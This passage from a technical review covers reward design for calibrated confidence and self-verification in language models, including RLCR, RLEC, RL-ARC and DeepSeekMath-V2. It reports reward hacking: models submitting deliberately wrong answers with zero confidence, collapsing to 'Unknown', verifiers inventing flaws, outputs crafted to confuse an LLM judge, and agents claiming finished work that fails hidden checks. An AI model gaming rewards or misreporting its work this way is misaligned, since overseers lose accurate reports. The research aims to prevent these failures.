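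By 2025, an OpenAI system had placed sixth against 330 human contestants at the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Ficek and colleagues measured how much retries still helped two NVIDIA models on the same problems. In their setup, a model writes up to 200 programs per round, submits ten varied ones, and sees the score for each subtask before the next round.

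| Submissions per problem | Nano (30B parameters) | Ultra (550B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 304 |
| 10, chosen without feedback | 361 | 344 |
| 50, with feedback between rounds | 468 | 502 |
| 200, without feedback | 461 | 505 |

With a single submission per problem, neither model came near the gold threshold of 438. Ultra passed it after 30 submissions and Nano after 40. Fifty submissions with feedback scored about as high as 200 without it, though the five rounds also involved writing up to 1,000 programs.

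On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passes, five rounds raised Nano's average from 8.6 solved problems to 9.4 and Ultra's from 9.0 to 9.6. The researchers suggest that this simpler feedback gave the models less information to use.

They then adapted Ultra for IOI 2026, where it scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, the best of whom scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it. The researchers had used the 2025 problems to choose their methods, but their system attempted the 2026 problems before they were published, so it couldn't have trained on them.

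An OpenAI system also won an exhibition match at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for leading competitive programmers. It solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, as Understanding AI reports in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder reports that it solved three problems fairly quickly but still hadn't solved the other two after two hours and several attempts. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest. The system had reason to keep working on those two because the judge rejected its earlier attempts. A user without a checker couldn't have given it that feedback.

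## Training that rewards calibrated confidence at submission

Penalizing retries doesn't affect a model that submits only once. That model still has to choose whether to answer and how much confidence to express, and ordinary RLVR gives it no incentive to make either choice carefully. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected reward of $p$, so even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know."

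Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It says it doesn't know on four attempts and guesses on the other four, and one guess is correct. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven attempts about −0.38 each. The average advantage of the four guesses is about +0.38, so training makes guessing more common even though three of the four guesses were wrong.

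Benchmarks that report only accuracy also reward guessing. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and abstains on the rest scores 60%, while one that guesses on the rest scores about 70%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Their 2026 version in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

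### Fewer abstentions after reasoning training

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use "attempt inflation" to mean the tendency of trained models to answer questions they would once have declined. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models on factual questions.

They also measured calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30.

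In the table, accuracy and ECE cover only questions that all the compared models attempted. The unanswered counts come from question sets that differ by family, so they are comparable only within a family.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat model | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
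| Qwen2.5 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat model | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chat model | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The 32B reasoning model left 63 questions unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the chat model, but it was no more accurate on the questions both attempted. The 14B model became less accurate and more overconfident, with only 10% of its answers right. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 78%.

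The table doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the change. The models trained on reasoning examples abstained about as rarely, although they only imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They may have learned to abstain less from R1, which was trained by reinforcement, but imitation was evidently enough to teach them. DeepSeek-R1 abstained less than DeepSeek-V3 and was better calibrated. Tu and colleagues say that these drawbacks are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They also count any response without an extractable answer as unanswered, so some apparent abstentions may be formatting failures.

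Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by testing one model before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with supporting paragraphs. Accuracy on those questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But ECE fell only because accuracy rose. Together, the accuracy and ECE figures imply that average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%.

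On six other benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After RLVR on mathematics, ECE on unrelated benchmarks rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, showed almost no change outside the training task. The models were already badly overconfident before RLVR, and RLVR made some of them moderately worse.

### Charging for wrong answers

A developer can discourage guessing by making a wrong answer worse than silence. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected reward for answering is

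$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is $0.8-0.2\times3=+0.2$, so it should answer.

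*TruthRL* (2025) uses a fixed version of this reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That may suit a casual question, but a user asking about a drug dose would want a higher threshold. With a fixed penalty, a developer would have to train another model for that user.

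Abstention also discards information. At a confidence threshold of $t=0.75$, a model abstains whether its chance of being right is 74% or 2%, so the user can't tell the two cases apart.

### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

Damani and colleagues have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

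$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

The squared error is called the Brier score, after a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. An answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of $1-0.01=0.99$ if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

Because $y$ is always 0 or 1, $y^2=y$ and the reward simplifies to $2cy-c^2$. Its expected value for a model with a chance $p$ of being right is

$$2pc-c^2=p^2-(p-c)^2$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains from being more accurate. A guess with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.09 if the model reports 30% and −0.40 if it reports 100%. A careful attempt with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.64 if the model reports 80%.

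RLCR is closely related to the threshold rewards. Multiplying a threshold reward by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, which leaves the decision to answer unchanged. Now suppose the model answers at every threshold up to its stated confidence and abstains at every higher one. Adding up its rewards gives

$$2\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt=2cy-c^2$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR trains the model for all thresholds at once, so the user can choose one later.

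### Scoring rules that reward deliberate mistakes

The Brier score on its own would be a poor reward. An honest model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model can therefore get a perfect score by writing an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. RLCR avoids this because its reward for being right is large enough to outweigh the squared error at every value of $p$.

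The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest forecasts, has no such safe weighting. It adds $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. If the reward for correctness is $\lambda$, an honest model's expected reward is

$$\lambda p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

For any finite $\lambda$, the expected reward falls as $p$ rises from zero, so on sufficiently hard questions the model does better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. At $\lambda=1$, this is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

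The next table shows an honest model's expected reward under several rules. Under all of them, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would gain by submitting one wherever its expected reward is negative.

| Reward | $p=0.3$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
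| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log score, the model soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier version, it made real predictions, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The log-score model did not fail this way on HotpotQA, where it reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR.

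Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and found that models do exploit these rewards on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with each reward on two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version omits two paragraphs from each question, so the model sometimes lacks the facts it needs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

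| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Original HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
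| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training on the Brier score alone destroyed the model's accuracy on every dataset. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse in their model, which produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness but doubling the weight of the Brier score still reduced accuracy to zero on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model stopped answering questions it was unlikely to get right. At the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

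The theory doesn't predict exactly when this will happen. Giving up should also have earned a higher reward on the hard BigMath problems, where the model was right only a third of the time, yet doubling the Brier score did no harm there. Tan and colleagues leave this question open.

They also tested rewards that are safe in theory but penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of them gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 80% lowers its expected reward by about 0.08 and claiming 40% lowers it by about 0.04, while under RLCR either claim lowers it by 0.04. Such a reward could suit uses where a confident mistake is especially harmful. But it also lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, so training may not produce honest effort even when honest effort provably earns the most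 reward.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained separate models on HotpotQA and on mathematics. For HotpotQA, they removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model had to learn when it lacked the evidence to answer. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. A model could have a perfect ECE and still score 0.5 by reporting its average accuracy every time.

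| Training on HotpotQA | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy (%) | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
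| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also beat the second model, a confidence estimator as large as the model answering the questions. On other tasks, RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of RLVR but seven times as high as on HotpotQA. On those other tasks, the RLCR-trained model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

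The results on mathematics were similar. ECE fell from 0.26 with RLVR to 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was 72.9% with RLVR and 72.7% with RLCR. On unrelated tasks, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower with RLCR.

RLCR models also write a short analysis of what might be wrong with their answer before stating a confidence. This analysis explains only a small part of the improvement in calibration. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the RLVR model to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

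To compare RLCR with abstention training, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the *TruthRL* reward on a different scale, so the threshold is the same. They argue that such training teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above 50%, and that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them. Their result fits this argument, but the test favoured RLCR. To measure calibration, they told the abstention model never to abstain and asked it for a numerical confidence, which it had not practised giving. The result also doesn't show how well the model chose when to abstain.

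Calibrated confidence can partly replace a missing checker. When the RLCR model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. This weighting needs no answer key or separate judge.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A user who wants a model to answer only when it is, for example, at least 90% likely to be right could use an RLCR model and discard answers with lower stated confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the threshold in the prompt and trains the model to abstain when its confidence is lower. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, also varied the threshold $t$ by question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, but its models ignored the threshold.

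He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty, just as it does with a penalty for retries. If two of eight answers are right and six are wrong, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 (at $t=0.1$) or 3 (at $t=0.75$). The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

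Without the division, the advantages are +0.83 and −0.28 at $t=0.1$, and +3 and −1 at $t=0.75$, so the threshold affects the update. But the penalty then grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, reaching 9 at $t=0.9$ and 99 at $t=0.99$, and questions with high thresholds can dominate training. The full method, called RLEC, therefore multiplies every reward by $(1-t)^b$. This doesn't change the confidence level above which answering is worthwhile, and raising $b$ from 0 to 1 during training gradually shrinks the largest penalties.

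With RLEC, Qwen3-4B became more selective as the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. The share of questions on which it abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target.

The next table compares RLEC with RLCR and ordinary RLVR on the pooled questions from eight benchmarks. For RLCR, the researchers discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the target. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 90%, with zero counted when the model met the target. At target $t$, a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, and the table reports the average over questions and targets.

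| Model | Method | Accuracy when it must answer (%) | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | RLVR | 58.2 | 4.9 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | RLCR | 57.4 | 9.0 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3 4B | RLEC | 57.4 | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | RLVR | 64.0 | 4.5 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3 30B | RLCR | 64.2 | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 30B | RLEC | 64.1 | 0.1 | 0.261 |

RLEC followed the targets more closely at both model sizes, but RLCR scored higher with the smaller model. RLEC also gives finer control. On AIME problems, its behaviour changed fairly smoothly as the target rose in steps of one percentage point, whereas the RLCR model only reported confidence in steps of ten. At low targets, RLEC mostly dropped wrong answers and kept right ones.

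RLEC failed seriously on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, though the pooled figures don't show it. When required to respond, the 30B model answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly. With RLEC its average shortfall was 36.8 points, barely better than RLVR's 37.2 and not far from the 45 points of a model that is always wrong. Its score was −0.132, versus −0.309 for RLVR. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, so the model still guessed far too often on the questions where users most need it to abstain.

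The evidence for gradually raising $b$ is also mixed. When $b$ was fixed at 1 throughout training, the abstention rates for different targets nearly overlapped, as they had in the earlier failed method. Yet He and colleagues report broadly similar benchmark results for every choice of $b$. Good average scores may therefore be weak evidence that a model follows the user's threshold.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

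RLCR can still reduce accuracy in practice, despite the proof that it rewards accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* on six mathematics benchmarks. RLCR was less accurate than RLVR by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for an 8B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

RL-ARC asks the model for two numbers, its confidence in the answer ($c_a$) and its confidence in the reasoning ($c_r$). It starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty:

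- If the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to $(c_a-c_r)^2$, so the two numbers should agree.
- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to $c_r^2$, so the model should have doubted its reasoning.

| Model | Method | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics ECE | Other tasks: accuracy (%) | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 0.50 |
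| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 |
| Llama 8B | RLVR | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B | RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy and was better calibrated than RLCR in every comparison. The gains in calibration came mainly from the penalty on wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on other tasks was 0.15 with that penalty alone and 0.21 with only the penalty on right answers.

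The mathematics suggests a simple reason. If both penalties have the same weight $w$, the reward is highest when the model reports

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+w\,p(1-p)}$$

This is slightly less than $p$ unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With $w=0.5$, a model that has a 60% chance of being right should report about 54%. RL-ARC therefore rewards slight underconfidence, which could offset the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions.

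The training software checks only the answer, so the reasoning confidence doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. A model that reaches the right answer by a bad argument isn't penalized for reporting full confidence in both the answer and the argument. Lee and Lee still report that stated confidence in the reasoning became better calibrated and that shallow reasoning became less common. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that its judgments can be wrong.

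### What the confidence refers to

All of these methods need a checker during training, and the model learns to predict that checker's results. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, a model can be perfectly calibrated to its results and still be overconfident about being right. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept all of those and 20% of the wrong ones. The tests then accept 44% of the programs, so training rewards the model for reporting 44% confidence.

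Developers choose training tasks that a program can score, so users without a checker are also likely to have tasks unlike the ones in training. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks therefore matters most to these users. It can be much worse than calibration on the training task, as it was for RLCR after training on HotpotQA, but it was slightly better in some of Lee and Lee's comparisons.

Calibrated confidence also doesn't justify an answer. A model that tests a few small cases and is right 95% of the time gets the most reward by reporting 95%, even if it proves nothing. The user learns how far to trust the answer but gets no argument for it. Teaching a model to score its own proofs addresses this more directly.

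### From single answers to coding agents

The experiments with RLCR, RLEC and RL-ARC all use questions with one short answer. A coding agent submits its work after dozens of commands, and can often gather more evidence first. In principle, RLCR's reward suits this situation well because it makes checking worthwhile even when the result doesn't change the patch.

Suppose an agent has a patch with a 60% chance of being right and cannot improve it. If it submits now and honestly reports 60%, its expected reward is $0.6^2=0.36$. If it first runs a test that shows for certain whether the patch works, it can report 100% when the patch works and 0% when it doesn't, and its expected reward rises to 0.60. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward is 0.60 with or without the test.

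The benefit depends on how informative the test is. A self-test that accepts every right patch and half of the wrong ones would pass 80% of the time, and a patch that passed would have a 75% chance of being right. The expected reward would be $0.8\times0.75^2=0.45$. A test that accepts anything would leave it at 0.36. An agent that learned how informative different tests are, and lost a little reward for each test it ran, would have a reason to stop when more tests were unlikely to add information.

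Reporting confidence also seems better suited to coding than abstaining. When Qwen3-Coder 30B couldn't read the test files in the ImpasseBench follow-up, 47% of its patches were still correct. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the agent should have withheld those patches, and the user would have lost a good starting point. An agent that submits the patch and reports 47% confidence gives the user that starting point and a warning to check it.

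Agents are currently far from reporting like this. In the *Multi-step SWE* experiments, when agents reported that their work was complete and named no problem, the work failed the hidden checks 57% of the time. If RLCR scored each of those reports as a claim of 100% confidence, the average reward would be −0.14, whereas stating 43% confidence each time would average 0.18. The reports were in words, so a user may not read every one as a claim of certainty, but they gave no number for how likely the work was to fail.

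Long runs would also make such training harder. RLCR training used 32 responses per question, and a repair run can take far more computation than a short answer. The agent might misjudge its chances because of an error it made many steps earlier, and a single score at the end wouldn't identify that error. Training would still need correct verdicts on finished repository work, but hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions or miss faults.

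## Training models to find flaws in their own proofs before submitting

A proof has to show why a result is true, so a calibrated estimate of how likely it is to be right isn't enough. Many proof problems have no short answer that a program can compare with a key, so ordinary RLVR can't score them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train on such problems by using a language model as the checker, then train the proof-writing model to check its own proofs in the same way.

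They started from the observation that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate LLM verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve its proof once the verifier pointed them out. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar problem in programming, where one of their models could repair other models' programs but not its own.

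### Training a verifier that reports real flaws

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

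The verifier then learned by reinforcement to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's score $s$. Its reward for predicting $s'$ was $1-|s'-s|$.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly scoring a bad proof as 0, even if the flaw it describes isn't there. The researchers therefore had experts score some of the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a verifier that invented a flaw lost most or all of its reward.

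The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise could reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

### A reward for admitting flaws

The next step was to train the generator, the model that writes the proofs. It writes a proof, analyses it in the verifier's format, and gives it a score. Its reward is

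$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score for it, and $m$ is the quality of the generator's analysis, from 0 to 1. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the reward when the analysis is sound ($m=1$).

| Verifier's view of the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
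| Correct | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |

If the reward covered only the proof, the last two rows would both earn 0, and a model's claim of success would not lower its reward. Under the actual reward, if all eight proofs in a group are fatally flawed and the model acknowledges this in only one response, GRPO reinforces that response as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. Training can therefore make a model more candid about problems it can't yet solve.

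A reward for admitting failure could also teach a model to fail on purpose, as some of the confidence rewards did. The weights prevent that here. Suppose the proof has a probability $p$ of getting full marks from the verifier and otherwise gets 0. When $p$ is below one half, the generator does best by scoring itself 0, and its expected reward is

$$0.76p+0.24(1-p)=0.24+0.52p$$

This rises with $p$, so a better proof always receives a higher reward than a deliberately bad one. The same is true for any weights that favour the proof over the self-assessment.

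The self-score is still cruder than a calibrated probability. If a proof has a 60% chance of being correct, the self-assessment term averages 0.144 when the generator gives itself full marks, 0.12 when it gives itself 0.5, and 0.096 when it gives itself 0. The generator should therefore claim full marks, whereas RLCR would reward it for reporting 60%. In theory, a self-awarded 1 means only that the proof is more likely right than wrong. This matters because the model later uses the same score to decide when to stop.

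### When the model stops revising

The generator is prompted to look for flaws and fix them until it can make no further progress, then report any that remain. On hard problems, it may find a flaw but reach its limit of 128,000 tokens before fixing it. The system then returns the proof and the self-analysis to the generator for revision. This repeats until the generator gives its own proof full marks or reaches the maximum number of attempts, which was eight in the longest runs.

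This gives the model a stopping rule that doesn't require an answer key, a test suite or a separate judge. If the model runs out of attempts first, the user still gets a proof with a list of its known problems. Coding agents that can't read the test files rarely provide a similar list with their code.

Shao and colleagues tried the rule on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), running 32 separate chains of revision on each. Proofs improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. When the model chose the best of its 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proof was much better than the average one. This suggests the scores were informative, but the judge of proof quality was the system's own final verifier, and the generator had started its training from a verifier's weights.

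For their main contest results, the researchers used a more expensive procedure with a different stopping rule:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times.
2. The system picks the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report a flaw.
3. The model writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs, and the new proofs join the pool.
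4. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, estimate that such a search could cost up to $3,000 per problem.

Repeated checks help most with flaws the model detects only occasionally. If each check has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the model can't detect that kind of flaw at all, 64 checks are no better than one. Requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject correct proofs. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a flaw in a correct proof, the proof will pass all 64 only about 4% of the time.

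### Results and who judged them

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part marks on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic and advanced | 99.0% and 61.9% | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems, single attempts | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | The system's own verifier |
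| IMO Shortlist 2024, with revision | Improved with more attempts | The system's own verifier |

The ProofBench percentages appear in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. The IMO and Chinese scores reached gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The researchers ran these evaluations themselves rather than entering the competitions officially, but human experts read the proofs, so the results don't depend on a model's grading of its own work.

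The experts' findings are weaker support for the self-scoring rule, because the contest proofs came from the 64-check search. Shao and colleagues report that the generator typically identified the genuine flaws in its proofs on problems it didn't fully solve. That would be valuable to a user with no checker, but they don't say how often it happened. They also don't report how often experts disagreed when the generator gave its own proof a 1, or what happens if training leaves out the self-assessment term. The contest scores show that the whole system works, but not how much of the improvement comes from rewarding honest self-assessment.

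### What later systems kept

The largest successor dropped that reward. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, and rewarded only the proof during reinforcement learning, not the self-assessment. They didn't compare training with and without the self-assessment reward, so their work shows that a strong system could do without it, but not that it was useless.

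Their system also uses a fixed rule to end the search, instead of letting the proof's writer decide when to stop. Two trained versions of the model each judge every proof eight times, and the search ends only if all 16 judgments give full marks. One version was trained by supervised fine-tuning on example proofs and critiques, the other by reinforcement learning. To test the rule, the researchers collected judgments of 300 mostly difficult proofs from an earlier run. They counted a proof as right if a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it full marks.

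| Judges | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement version | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The chosen rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues accept this because a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool and the system may still submit it, while a wrongly accepted proof ends the search. Requiring only 14 favourable judgments would have accepted about one extra wrong proof for each extra correct one.

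Official graders gave the system's IMO 2026 entry 30 points out of 42, one above the threshold for gold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The panel had unanimously accepted proofs of the four solved problems and never accepted one for the others, so the stopping rule led to no false acceptances in the contest. The judges' average scores were less accurate, at about two points above the official scores for the proofs of the two unsolved problems.

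The approach has also helped smaller models. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model partly on 410,000 examples of writing proofs and 400,000 of verifying them, all generated by another DeepSeek model. It scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems. A former gold medallist graded all the solutions except one long geometry proof, which a language model graded using a reference solution.

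In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a judge to train a 30-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each complete proof. They warn that such a reward is more vulnerable to the judge's quirks than an answer check is. Their software replaces responses that have severe repetition or broken formatting before they reach the judge, so the model can't earn a reward by confusing the judge in these ways. A well-formatted proof can still earn a reward if the judge overlooks an error in it.

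### A learned checker and its blind spots

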